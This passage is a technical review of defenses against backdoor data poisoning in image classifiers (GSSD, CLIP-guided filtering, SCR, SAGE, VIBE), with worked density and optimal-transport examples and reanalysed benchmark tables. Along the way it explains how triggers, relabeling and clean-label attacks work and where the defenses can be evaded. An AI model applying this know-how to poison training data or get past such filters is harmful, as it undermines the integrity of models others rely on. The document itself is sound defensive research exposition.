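Here $p(u)$ is the bell-curve density, which is easy to compute, and the determinant measures how much $g$ stretches or squeezes space around $z$. For example, a single feature might usually be near 3 for frogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The function $g(z) = 2z - 6$ maps it to a standard bell curve and stretches distances by a factor of 2. A frog with a value of 3 lands at $u = 0$, where the bell curve has height 0.40, so its density is $2 \times 0.40 = 0.80$. An image with a value of 5 lands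 at $u = 4$ and gets a density of about 0.0003. Without the determinant, a flow could raise every score by mapping every input close to zero.

Real flows handle many features at once and bend space instead of just scaling it. Each flow in GSSD has only two steps. In each step, one part of the vector determines how to scale and shift the rest, which keeps the function invertible and the determinant easy to compute. GSSD trains each flow for 50 epochs to maximize the average log-density of the images with that flow's label.

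A flow could also work on raw pixels, but as mentioned earlier, density models of pixels can assign high likelihood to strange images. The likelihood depends heavily on simple properties such as smoothness, which an airplane in a clear sky shares with many other things, and the stamped square covers only 4 of the 1,024 pixels. The defense has to detect a mismatch between an image's label and its content, and self-supervised features represent content much more directly than pixels do.

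### Finding the target class

GSSD first determines which class, if any, the attacker has targeted. If it flags none, it trains an ordinary classifier on all the data, so the defense should not reduce accuracy when the dataset is unpoisoned. The test depends on how poisoning changes the features, and Sabolić and colleagues distinguish two cases. *Non-disruptive poisoning* leaves an image's features near those of its true class, as BadNets, Blend and WaNet do on CIFAR-10. *Disruptive poisoning* moves them away from those of all clean images, as LC does.

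For non-disruptive poisoning, GSSD takes each flow and averages the log-density it assigns to all the images with other labels. The airplane flow should stand out, since it has learned from stamped images of every other class. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the label "airplane" covers about 10,000 images. If the attacker drew the 5,000 poisoned ones evenly from the other nine classes, about 556 are frogs, or 5.6% of the total. Suppose a typical frog has a density of 9 under an accurate model of frogs. An accurate model of everything labeled "airplane" then gives it a density of about 0.5, while the truck flow, which has hardly seen a frog, might give it 0.0001. In logarithms that is −0.7 against −9.2. (Real flows are only approximations, so the gap will be less tidy.)

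Sabolić and colleagues flag a class when its average exceeds 0.6, presumably on a rescaled score, since log-densities have no fixed range. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, every threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 flagged only the right class at poisoning rates from 1% to 20%. At 0.1%, with only five or six frogs among the 5,050 images labeled "airplane", the test found nothing and the backdoor remained.

Disruptive poisoning needs another test because the poisoned images resemble none of the other classes. For each image, GSSD finds the highest density that the flow of any class other than its label assigns to it. A real airplane usually gets at least a modest value from the bird or ship flow, whereas an image altered by LC gets nearly zero from all of them. A histogram of these values for the target class therefore has two peaks. GSSD finds the valley between them and flags the class if more than 5%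 of its images fall below the valley. LC altered 25% of the airplanes in the main experiment. When LC altered only 6.5%, GSSD detected the attack with thresholds of 1% and 5% but missed it with thresholds of 10% and 20%.

The same trigger can be disruptive on one dataset and non-disruptive on another. For the ImageNet images, the BadNets trigger was a small Apple logo and the target class was acorns. With 39,000 training images in 30 classes, a poisoning rate of 10% gives three images with the logo for every genuine acorn image. GSSD classified this attack as disruptive. One plausible reason is that the logo appeared often enough for the encoder to represent it as image content, the risk with SimCLR discussed earlier. Some settings of the histogram test flagged the acorns and also, wrongly, the mosques.

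### Scoring the images in the target class

Once it has a target class, GSSD scores each image with that label by comparing two densities:

$$s_y(z) = \frac{p_y(z)}{\max_{y' \neq y} p_{y'}(z)}$$

The numerator is the density under the flow for the image's own label $y$, and the denominator is the highest density under any other flow. The example below continues with invented densities.

| Image labeled "airplane" | Density under the airplane flow | Highest density under another flow | Ratio $s$ |
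|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine airplane | 4.5 | 0.05 (bird) | 90 |
| Frog with the BadNets square | 0.5 | 9 (frog) | 0.06 |
| Airplane altered by LC | 2 | 0.0001 (bird) | 20,000 |

The stamped frog has a low ratio because the frog flow assigns it a far higher likelihood than the airplane flow does. The LC image has a very high ratio because the airplane flow was trained on many images altered in the same way, while the other flows were trained on none like them. So the most suspicious images are those with the lowest ratios if the poisoning is non-disruptive, and those with the highest if it is disruptive.

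The preprint states these directions backwards, both in the text and in its formula for the final score. (It also describes the 5% threshold once as a minimum and once as a maximum.) The experiments must have used the directions given here, because 92.6% of the new labels in the BadNets test were right. GSSD never gives a suspicious image the target label back, so if it had picked out genuine airplanes by mistake, every new label would have been wrong.

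### Splitting, relabeling and fine-tuning

For non-disruptive attacks, GSSD relabels the most suspicious 15% of the images in the target class, keeps the least suspicious 30%, and discards the rest. Each relabeled image gets the non-target class whose flow gives it the highest density. A new classifier trains on the kept images and all the images from other classes, then trains for two more epochs at a low learning rate on only the relabeled images. For disruptive attacks, GSSD keeps only 15% of the target class and relabels nothing, because a badly distorted image offers little evidence of any other class.

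These shares are fixed, although the defender doesn't know how many images the attacker has altered. If all the poisoned images come from other classes, CIFAR-10 splits as follows:

| Poisoning rate | Images labeled "airplane" | Poisoned among them | Relabeled | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 5,500 |
| 1% | 5,500 | 500 | 825 | 1,650 | 3,025 |

At a 10% poisoning rate, the split can work well. A perfect ranking would fill the relabeled group with poisoned images and the kept group with real airplanes, although 2,000 real airplanes would be dropped. At 1%, GSSD relabels 825 images although only 500 are poisoned, so at least 325 real airplanes get a wrong label, such as bird or ship. It also drops most of the remaining airplanes. Above about 23%, the kept 30% of images labeled "airplane" outnumber the 5,000 real airplanes, so some of the kept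 images must be poisoned.

The accuracy figures agree with this arithmetic at low poisoning rates. When 1% of the images were poisoned, GSSD lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4 points on the three attacks that Sabolić and colleagues tried, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 points at 5%. They also varied the shares of the target class that they kept and relabeled under Adap-Blend, which also poisons 1%. With 40% kept, accuracy was 91.5% when they relabeled 15%, 89.1% at 30% and 87.4% at 40%.

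Overall accuracy probably understates the harm to the target class. A loss of 4 points means 400 more errors on the 10,000 test images, only 1,000 of which are airplanes. The final fine-tuning includes no image labeled "airplane", which may make the classifier less likely to predict that class at all. Consistent with this, the success rates at 1% poisoning were between 0.01% and 0.05%, well below the roughly 0.6% that ordinary mistakes would produce in a classifier without a backdoor. A defender who cares about the target class should measure its accuracy separately.

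### Results

Sabolić and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, except for LC (2.5%) and the two Adap attacks (1%).

| Data | Attack | ACC, no defense (%) | ACC, GSSD (%) | ASR, GSSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 94.9 | 91.7 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 94.2 | 92.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94.3 | 93.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LC | 94.9 | 92.8 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ISSBA | 94.5 | 93.9 | 0.6 |
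| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 95.2 | 92.4 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 95.0 | 92.7 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | BadNets | 95.3 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | Blend | 93.7 | 93.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | WaNet | 93.5 | 93.4 | 1.3 |
| VGGFace2, 30 people | BadNets | 93.2 | 95.2 | 0.1 |
| VGGFace2, 30 people | Blend | 92.8 | 94.2 | 0.4 |
| VGGFace2, 30 people | WaNet | 93.7 | 94.9 | 0.1 |

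GSSD's average ASR over the seven CIFAR-10 attacks is 0.48%, against 15.05% for DBD. Nearly all of that difference comes from Adap-Blend. Without it, the averages are 0.5% and 0.9%, too close to the rate of ordinary mistakes to rank the two methods. The strongest argument for GSSD is therefore its resistance to Adap-Blend, which also defeated two other training-time defenses, anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and adaptive splitting (ASD), with ASRs of 82% and 94%.

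GSSD is also faster than DBD. On the same graphics card, GSSD took 1.7 hours for CIFAR-10, including 15 minutes for the flows and the filtering, while DBD took 5.4 hours. DBD spends most of its time on semi-supervised training, which GSSD replaces with ordinary training on the cleaned data.

Sabolić and colleagues restricted the method to attacks with one target class. In an all-to-all attack, every label includes some images from another class, so every flow learns some of another class's content and no single class necessarily stands out. They leave such attacks to future work, though an attacker is free to use one.

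### Which parts of the defense do the work

Filtering alone worked badly against the simplest attack. The table gives ASRs on CIFAR-10 with and without the final fine-tuning on relabeled images.

| Training data | Fine-tuned on relabeled images? | BadNets (%) | Blend (%) | WaNet (%) | Adap-Patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the poisoned data | No | 100 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 81.0 |
| All the poisoned data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
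| Filtered data | No | 95.9 | 51.0 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Filtered and relabeled data together | No | 3.7 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Filtered data | Yes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

A classifier trained on the filtered data still put 95.9% of BadNets images in the target class, and two epochs of fine-tuning reduced this to 0.14%. Since fifty BadNets images are enough for a backdoor on CIFAR-10, a filter that misses 1% of 5,000 poisoned images may achieve almost nothing by itself. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with their 32 leftover images. Fine-tuning on relabeled images reduced the rate to 1.5% even for a network trained on all the poisoned data, unfiltered. Filtering was sufficient against Adap-Patch, but against BadNets and Blend the density model is useful mainly for finding some poisoned images with high confidence and guessing their true classes, and it doesn't have to find them all.

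The guesses were right for 88% to 93% of relabeled images under BadNets, Blend, WaNet and ISSBA, but for only 42.1% under Adap-Patch and 36.5% under Adap-Blend. Sabolić and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the design of the Adap attacks, which makes poisoned images resemble the target class, but the fixed shares probably account for much of the difference. Both attacks poison 500 images and GSSD relabels 825, so neither figure could have exceeded 61% if it covers all relabeled images. The wrong labels reduce accuracy but did little to help the attacker, because any label other than "airplane" weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

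A small ordinary classifier, trained on the same features in place of the flows, could not identify the target class. Once given the target class, it filtered and relabeled images about as well as the flows, with attack success rates of 0.05% for BadNets, 0.3% for Blend and 1.3% for WaNet. A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 across the classes, so they show which class fits an image best but not whether any class fits it well. The class-level tests depend on how well a class fits, which may be why they failed with the classifier.

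The features made a larger difference. With an encoder trained on the poisoned labels, Blend still had an ASR of 76.4%, and accuracy under both Blend and BadNets fell to about 76%, but WaNet's ASR was only 0.4%. Sabolić and colleagues also tried CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the web with their captions. Its features gave ASRs of 0.1% for BadNets, 0.9% for Blend and 0.8% for WaNet. These results were as good as SimCLR's and didn't require training an encoder on the suspect data.

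### Filtering with pre-trained models

More recent work has taken up that option. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP directly as a classifier. CLIP can compare a picture with the names of the classes, so the defender needs neither a new encoder nor a density model. Their method, CGD, calculates two losses for every training image:

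- CLIP's loss on the given label, $-\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x)$, which is high for a frog labeled "airplane".
- The loss of an ordinary network after five epochs of training on the poisoned data, which is unusually low for images with a trigger, because the network learns the shortcut early.

The second loss is meant to catch clean-label attacks, in which poisoned images have correct labels, so their CLIP loss should not be unusually high. CGD ranks all the images by each loss. It treats an image as suspect if it is in the top 10% by CLIP's loss or the bottom 10% by the network's, and as clean if it is outside both the top 20% by CLIP's loss and the bottom 20% by the network's. It does not use the rest. The suspect group is deliberately broad. On CIFAR-10 it contains between 5,000 and 10,000 images, so if 2,500 images are poisoned, they make up at most half of the group.

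CGD starts from a network that already has the backdoor, so it has to remove the backdoor. It fine-tunes the network on the clean group, lowers the network's confidence in the given labels of the suspect group, and pulls its predictions for those images toward CLIP's. The last step resembles relabeling, with CLIP's probabilities in place of a single new label, and it matters just as much here. Fine-tuning on the clean group alone left an average ASR of 86%. Adding the second step lowered it to 53.5%, and adding the third lowered it to 0.1%.

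In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, which used eleven attacks, including three clean-label ones, CGD averaged 0.2% ASR and 93.2% ACC. CGD took under three minutes once the suspect network was trained. Eight other defenses had average ASRs between 20% and 46%, but these comparisons depend heavily on the setup. For example, Xu and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% for DBD against Blend, while DBD's inventors had reported 1.7%.

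This works even when CLIP is inaccurate, as long as it does better than guessing. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy was 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and every attack's ASR stayed at or below 5%. But on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, CLIP identified only 13.4% of the digits, hardly more than the 10% expected by chance. An attack called BPP, which slightly reduces the number of colors in an image, kept an ASR of 100% there. Blend's ASR fell to 0.1% on the same data because the attack could still be detected from the network's own loss. A defender with medical scans or factory images should therefore check how well CLIP recognizes the classes before relying on it.

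Using CLIP also means trusting its training data, which came from the open web. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites an attack that backdoored CLIP by poisoning 0.01% of its training samples. The paper also reports that such samples have unusually few close neighbors in CLIP's feature space, so general-purpose outlier detectors find them with high accuracy. This resembles the disruptive case in GSSD.

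Pre-trained models can also be used to find the trigger itself. In *From Detection to Correction* (2025), five vision-language models describe each face image in the training set, and the defender flags an image as poisoned if at least three of its descriptions point to a trigger. This method needs no features or class models, but it presumably works only when the trigger is visible.

Features learned from the poisoned labels are not useless if the defender has some trusted images. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, start from a network trained on the poisoned data and assume 30 clean images per class. They approximate each suspect image's features by a weighted average of the clean features from its labeled class, and subtract. A remainder $r$ may contain ordinary variation that the 30 images did not cover, so its size proves little. But if many remainders in one class point the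 same way, a trigger is a likely cause. To find such a shift, they model the remainders of each class $c$ as a mixture of two bell curves:

$$p(r \mid c) = (1 - \pi_c)\,\mathcal{N}(r; 0, I) + \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(r; u_c, I)$$

The first curve is centered on zero and describes clean images. The second is centered on an unknown shift $u_c$ and covers a share $\pi_c$ of the class. SCR flags classes whose shift is far larger than typical across the classes, then removes the images furthest along that shift.

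On three datasets and up to twelve attacks, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged under 2% of the clean ones. Retraining on the remaining images gave an average ASR below 1%. These results are better than GSSD's with supervised features, but SCR, unlike GSSD, requires someone to verify 30 images per class, which comes to 300 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on CIFAR-100. Like GSSD, SCR assumes a single target class.

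*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tests whether supervised features are bad at exposing wrong labels in general, or only when the network learned from the attacker's labels. Many comparisons of this kind don't separate the two explanations. The study ran identical detectors on DINOv2 features and on features from two copies of one supervised network, one trained on the poisoned labels and the other on clean ones. The two copies gave very different results, although only their training labels differed. The copy trained on clean labels is only a control, since a defender who had those labels wouldn't need a detector.

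Clean-label attacks remain the hardest for all these filters to detect. GSSD was tested against only one, LC, which distorts images strongly enough to make them outliers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that poisoned images that imitate the target class can evade any check that compares labels with image content. A correctly labeled poisoned image that stays close to real airplane images would pass both of GSSD's tests.

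*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap with a few expert-verified images, some clean and some poisoned. It trains an encoder on CIFAR-100, separate from the data under attack, and classifies each suspect image by a similarity-weighted vote among the verified ones. The encoder's training mimics this vote, and nothing is fitted to the verified images, which are too few to train a classifier. Han and colleagues report that, against four clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, only SAGE suppressed the backdoor without discarding too much data. The one competitor with a much lower ASR discarded so many images that accuracy fell below 50%. However, verified poisoned images are hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images.

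## Inferring the true labels while training

Filters such as DBD's and GSSD's have to separate trustworthy labels from untrustworthy ones, and their mistakes either let poisoned images through or throw away good labels. VIBE (variational inference for backdoor elimination), which Sabolić and colleagues presented at ICCV 2025, mostly avoids this separation. It assumes that every image has an unobserved true label, and uses the label in the dataset only as evidence about it. During training, VIBE repeatedly estimates the true labels from the images and their dataset labels, and trains the classifier on the estimates.

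The idea comes from research on mistaken labels. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) already treated the correct label as hidden and the given one as observed. That method learns partly by reconstructing the images, while VIBE uses features from an encoder and must handle label errors that an attacker planted.

### A model with hidden labels

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its given label and $l$ its true label. VIBE learns two things. One is $p(l \mid x)$, the classifier that the defender wants. The other is $p(y \mid l, x)$, a model of how true labels turn into given ones, including through the attacker's relabeling. Summing over the possible true labels gives the probability of the given label:

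$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_l p(y \mid l, x)\, p(l \mid x)$$

Suppose the only classes are airplane and frog, and under the label model, 80% of given labels are right. For a frog image stamped with the trigger and labeled "airplane", the classifier gives "frog" a probability of 0.7 and "airplane" 0.3. The probability of the given label is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

Training tries to raise the logarithm of this probability, summed over all the images. Because the true labels are hidden, VIBE introduces an estimate $q(l)$ for each image and works with a lower bound:

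$$\ln p(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \sum_l q(l) \ln \frac{p(y \mid l, x)\, p(l \mid x)}{q(l)}$$

The two sides are equal when $q$ is proportional to the two products in the sum. Here the products are 0.24 for airplane and 0.14 for frog, so $q$ is 63% airplane and 37% frog. Any other estimate gives a value lower than ln 0.38, which is −0.97. An even split, for instance, gives −1.00.

VIBE raises the bound with *expectation-maximization* (EM), a standard method for models with hidden quantities. The E-step updates the estimates $q$ while the network stays fixed, and the M-step then updates the network using those estimates, which stay fixed.

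The bound alone does not protect against backdoors. A network that classifies every frog image stamped with the trigger as an airplane fits the given labels very well, so the bound is high for a backdoored network too. Whether VIBE learns a clean classifier depends on a restriction in the E-step and on the network's starting point.

### One E-step by hand

Without a constraint, the E-step would assign the stamped frog a 63% probability of being an airplane, as the attacker wants. VIBE constrains the estimates by fixing each class's share of the data. With four images and equal shares, the airplane probabilities must sum to two, and so must the frog probabilities.

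This turns the E-step into an *optimal transport* problem, the problem of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Each image has one unit of label to send out, and each class has to receive its share. Sending image $i$ to class $l$ costs $-\ln P_{il}$, where $P_{il} = p(y_i \mid l, x_i)\, p(l \mid x_i)$. If $Q_{il}$ is the amount sent, the E-step maximizes

$$\sum_{i,l} Q_{il} \ln P_{il} + \frac{1}{\lambda} H(Q)$$

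The entropy $H(Q)$ is larger when an image's label is spread over several classes, and a larger $\lambda$ gives the entropy less weight. The solution has the form $Q_{il} = u_i\, P_{il}^{\lambda}\, v_l$, with one factor for each image and one for each class. *Sinkhorn scaling* finds these factors by alternately rescaling the rows, so that each image's amounts add up to 1, and the columns, so that each class gets its share.

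The table works this out for four images with $\lambda = 1$, again assuming that 80% of the given labels are right.

| Image | Given label | Classifier (airplane / frog) | $P$ (airplane / frog) | Frog, without fixed shares | Frog, with fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | airplane | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.72 / 0.02 | 3% | 10% |
| Another airplane | airplane | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.04 | 6% | 20% |
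| Frog | frog | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.72 | 97% | 99% |
| Stamped frog | airplane | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.24 / 0.14 | 37% | 70% |

After dividing each row of $P$ by its sum, the airplane column totals 2.57 and the frog column 1.43. Sinkhorn scaling therefore multiplies the airplane column by 2/2.57 and the frog column by 2/1.43, so that each totals 2. Rescaling the rows again gives the stamped frog a 51% probability of being a frog, and further rounds raise this to 70%. Its probabilities change the most because the evidence about it was the most evenly divided.

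VIBE uses $\lambda = 25$, as Sabolić and colleagues state in their supplement. This raises every entry of $P$ to the 25th power, so nearly all the weight goes to one class. For the stamped frog, that class is frog because the shares are fixed, and would otherwise be airplane.

Restricting the classes to equal shares suits the usual benchmark very well. At a poisoning rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 images labeled "airplane", but equal shares allow only 5,000, so the E-step has to move as many images out of the class as the attacker put in. VIBE does learn the shares during training, but they can hardly change because it multiplies the learned numbers by 0.02 before converting them into shares. One class becomes twice as common as another only if their numbers differ by about 35, and the training steps are small. This does no harm on the benchmark datasets, whose classes are equal or nearly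 equal in size. A defender with 9,000 airplanes and 1,000 frogs would need to set the shares differently, or the E-step would relabel thousands of genuine airplanes.

Fixed shares can't be the whole defense, because VIBE also reduces the ASR of an all-to-all attack to 1.2%. This attack moves as many images into each class as out of it, so every label still covers 5,000 images. To counter it, the classifier's confidence in what an image shows has to outweigh the given label.

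### Training on the estimates

For each image, the M-step reduces the loss

$$-\sum_l q(l) \ln p(l \mid x) \;-\; \sum_l q(l) \ln p(y \mid l, x)$$

The first term is cross-entropy with the estimated label in place of the given one. If the estimated label for the stamped frog is 70% "frog", this term pulls the classifier toward "frog". The second term teaches the label model that some frogs are labeled "airplane". The stamped image stays in the training set and weakens the connection between the square and airplanes, much as GSSD's relabeled images do.

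Both models rest on *prototypes*, vectors that each represent a class. The encoder turns an image into a feature vector $v$ of length 1, and each true class has a prototype $\mu_l$, also of length 1. The classifier is

$$p(l \mid x) \propto \pi_l \exp(\kappa\, v \cdot \mu_l)$$

where $\pi_l$ is the class's share and $\kappa$ is 10 for datasets with up to 30 classes. If an image's features have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the frog prototype and 0.5 with the airplane prototype, the odds are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, in favor of frog. This formula follows from assuming that the features of each class form a kind of bell curve on the surface of a sphere, so the classifier is also a simple generative model of the features.

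The given labels also have prototypes, $\eta_y$. In the full version of VIBE, the label model compares $\eta_y$ with the sum $\mu_l + v$, so an image's chance of being mislabeled can depend on its content, such as a square in the corner. A simpler version leaves out $v$ and gives every frog image the same chance of being labeled "airplane". When Sabolić and colleagues plotted the features after a BadNets attack with one target class, the given-label prototype of that class lay in the middle of all the classes, because images from every class carried that label. The true-class prototypes, which are the only ones VIBE uses at test time, lay at their own clusters.

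Training takes 30,000 steps of 256 images each, or about 154 passes through CIFAR-10, with an E-step every 1,000 steps. The estimated labels matched the true ones for 99% of images on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. The 1% of wrong labels on CIFAR-10 amounts to 500 images, ten times as many as BadNets needs to create a backdoor, but thousands of other stamped images with correct labels counteract them.

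EM can converge to very different solutions depending on its starting point. With a randomly initialized encoder, the classifier's probabilities carry no information about the images, so the result depends entirely on the given labels. VIBE therefore begins like DBD, by training the encoder on the poisoned images without labels. Sabolić and colleagues used the self-supervised method All4One and found that it made the later training converge faster and to a higher bound. SimCLR and BYOL also worked. The protection is weaker if the attacker targets the self-supervised stage, as the CTRL attack does.

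### Removing outlying groups of images

Inferring the true label doesn't help against a clean-label attack, because the given label is already true. The E-step confirms that an altered airplane is an airplane, and the M-step then trains the network on the trigger. VIBE handles these attacks with a separate step before the main training, which deletes the altered images if they form an outlying group in the self-supervised feature space:

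1. Connect each image to its 50 nearest neighbors in feature space.
2. Split the resulting graph into densely connected groups, one more than the number of classes, so eleven on CIFAR-10.
3. Find the group with the largest average distance from the others, and delete its images if that distance exceeds 0.275.

Sabolić and colleagues ran VIBE on CIFAR-10 with and without this step.

| Attack | ASR, no defense (%) | ASR, VIBE without removal (%) | ASR, VIBE with removal (%) | ACC, VIBE with removal (%) |
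|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 94.4 |
| LC | 99.9 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 94.3 |
| SIG | 98.0 | 45.0 | 14.7 | 92.7 |
| CLBA | 80.0 | 89.3 | 14.1 | 94.1 |

Against CLBA, the inference alone was worse than no defense, and most of the protection came from deleting images. The threshold therefore matters a lot for clean-label attacks, but its sensitivity was tested only on BadNets, where the deletion step removes nothing. The step also deletes at most one group, so an attacker who creates two separate outlying groups might keep one.

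It is unclear why 6% of LC images still end up in the target class. Used as a detector, VIBE found practically all the images that LC had altered. The fixed class shares may be partly responsible. Deleting 1,250 images leaves 3,750 in the target class, while an equal share of the remaining 48,750 is 4,875. The E-step then fills the gap with about 1,100 images from other classes, which could make the classifier predict the target class too often, with or without a trigger. A few missed images could also explain the result.

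### How large is the lead?

The main comparison on CIFAR-10 covers eight attacks. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs) for both versions of VIBE and four of the five competing defenses. VAB (Victim and Beneficiary) trains a backdoored network on part of the data and then uses it to help train a clean one.

| Attack | VIBE, full | VIBE, simpler | ABL | DBD | ASD | VAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
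| BadNets | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Blend | 0.0 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| WaNet | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Frequency | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Adap-Patch | 8.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Adap-Blend | 9.0 | 36.7 | 81.9 | 99.9 | 93.9 | 29.1 |
| LC | 6.0 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 16.6 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 92.2 |
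| Average, as printed | 3.2 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 42.7 | 18.0 |
| Average, recomputed | 3.2 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 37.8 | 17.6 |

In the preprint's August 2025 revision, which Sabolić and colleagues posted after ICCV had accepted the paper, the printed averages for the competing defenses do not match the rows they summarize. VIBE's lead over ABL, the best competitor, is more than 12 points by the printed averages but 9 when recalculated from the rows. The errors don't all favor VIBE. In the supplement's comparison on clean-label attacks, a defense called CBD has a printed average of 12.9%, close to VIBE's 11.4%, but its three rows average 21.2%.

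In their conference abstract, Sabolić and colleagues write that VIBE outperforms earlier defenses "across all tested scenarios", which is true of the averages but not of every attack. ABL, DBD and VAB did better than the full version of VIBE against Adap-Patch, and ABL, DBD and ASD did better against LC. VIBE leads on average only because of Adap-Blend. Without that attack, the full version averages 2.4%, compared with 2.2% for ABL and 1.2% for DBD.

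VIBE has a clearer advantage in accuracy. It averages 94.3% over the eight attacks, compared with about 91.7% for DBD and 87.8% for ABL. Its ASR of 9.0% on Adap-Blend is also far lower than any competitor's. The comparison somewhat favors ABL, because Sabolić and colleagues chose its main setting separately for each attack to get the lowest ASR, which a real defender could not do.

The VIBE paper doesn't compare VIBE with GSSD, although it cites GSSD and two of its three authors developed that method. On the six CIFAR-10 attacks that both papers cover, the published ASRs average 0.5% for GSSD and 4.1% for the full version of VIBE. VIBE has higher accuracy, 94.2% against 92.6%, and can handle all-to-all attacks, which GSSD was not designed for. Both sets of results come from the same type of network and the same poisoning rates, so they should be roughly comparable, but a direct test would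 have been better.

The scores of the competing defenses are also uncertain. Xu and colleagues measured an ASR of 98.3% for DBD against LC on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.0% in VIBE's comparison. For ABL against WaNet, they measured 81.2%, compared with 2.2%. They used a poisoning rate of 5% instead of 10% for most attacks, but that hardly explains such large gaps.

On CIFAR-100, the full version of VIBE averaged an ASR of 0.5% across four attacks, while the best competitor, ASD, averaged 15.5%. CBD failed against all four attacks, but the other competitors' averages come mostly from one or two failures, such as DBD's ASR of 100% against the Frequency attack. On 30 ImageNet classes, VIBE averaged 0.1%, and VAB, ABL and DBD were all at or below 0.5%, so they differ meaningfully only in accuracy. The full version of VIBE reached 96.8% accuracy, VAB 94.6% and DBD 90.2%.

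Letting the label model see the image, which is the difference between the full and simpler versions, reduced the ASR from 36.7% to 9.0% against Adap-Blend but raised it from 1.1% to 8.6% against Adap-Patch. Nobody has explained why the effects differ. Both attacks poison only 1% of the images. Sabolić and colleagues argue that low poisoning rates make VIBE's task easier because more of the given labels are true, and VIBE stayed robust against BadNets at rates from 0.1% to 20%. But the fixed shares also have less effect at 1%, since they force only about 500 images out of the target class.

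Most of VIBE's training time goes to self-supervised pre-training. On CIFAR-100, this stage took 8.5 hours on an RTX A4500 graphics card, and the rest of the training took 0.9 hours. After the same pre-training, DBD needed another 5.4 hours. ASD and VAB, which don't need pre-training, took 3.8 and 2.7 hours in total.

### Two attacks at once, and the attacker's relabeling rule

Benchmarks normally test one attack at a time, although an attacker could use two, or two attackers could poison the same dataset. Sabolić and colleagues poisoned one copy of CIFAR-10 with both BadNets and LC, then tested each trigger alone and both together.

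| Defense | ASR, BadNets (%) | ASR, LC (%) | ASR, both triggers (%) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 79.1 |
| VIBE, simpler | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 93.8 |
| VIBE, full | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 93.5 |

In the earlier comparison, DBD kept ASR to 1.0% for BadNets and 0.0% for LC when each attack was used alone. The researchers blame its filter for its failure against the two together. Once the trusted half contains some poisoned images, DBD could enter the feedback loop suspected with Adap-Blend. VIBE's ASR for LC was lower here than when LC was the only attack. This is hard to explain, and it suggests that differences of a few points between runs mean little. The test covers only one pair of attacks on one dataset, but it shows that a defense that works against two attacks separately may not work against both at once.

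VIBE also estimates how the attacker changed the labels. In the simpler version, $p(y \mid l)$ is a table with the probability of each given label for each true class. After an all-to-all BadNets attack, the correct table has 0.9 for each class's own label and 0.1 for the next class's. VIBE's table matched these values to one decimal place for eight of the ten given labels and was off by at most 0.2 for the other two. A defender who sees that a tenth of the 3s have been relabeled as 4s knows which images to inspect. The table contains no information about the trigger, and it would look normal after a clean-label attack.

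### Starting from a frozen foundation model

A defender can skip the pre-training by using a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose network such as CLIP or DINOv2. This variant of VIBE computes features with a frozen DINOv2 and trains only the model on top of it. Sabolić and colleagues compared it with other methods based on frozen models, using seven attacks on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and five on ImageNet-1k, the standard thousand-class version of ImageNet.

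| Method | CIFAR-10, ACC / ASR (%) | CIFAR-100, ACC / ASR (%) | ImageNet-1k, ACC / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on all the labels | 98.1 / 6.7 | 60.6 / 57.7 | 78.8 / 3.7 |
| CLIP with class names, no training | 94.2 / 0.4 | 74.1 / 0.4 | 69.0 / 0.1 |
| DBD | 99.3 / 3.0 | 90.7 / 3.8 | 81.6 / 1.0 |
| VIBE, simpler | 99.3 / 0.1 | 92.3 / 0.0 | 83.0 / 0.0 |
| VIBE, full | 99.3 / 0.2 | 91.6 / 0.6 | 81.3 / 0.1 |

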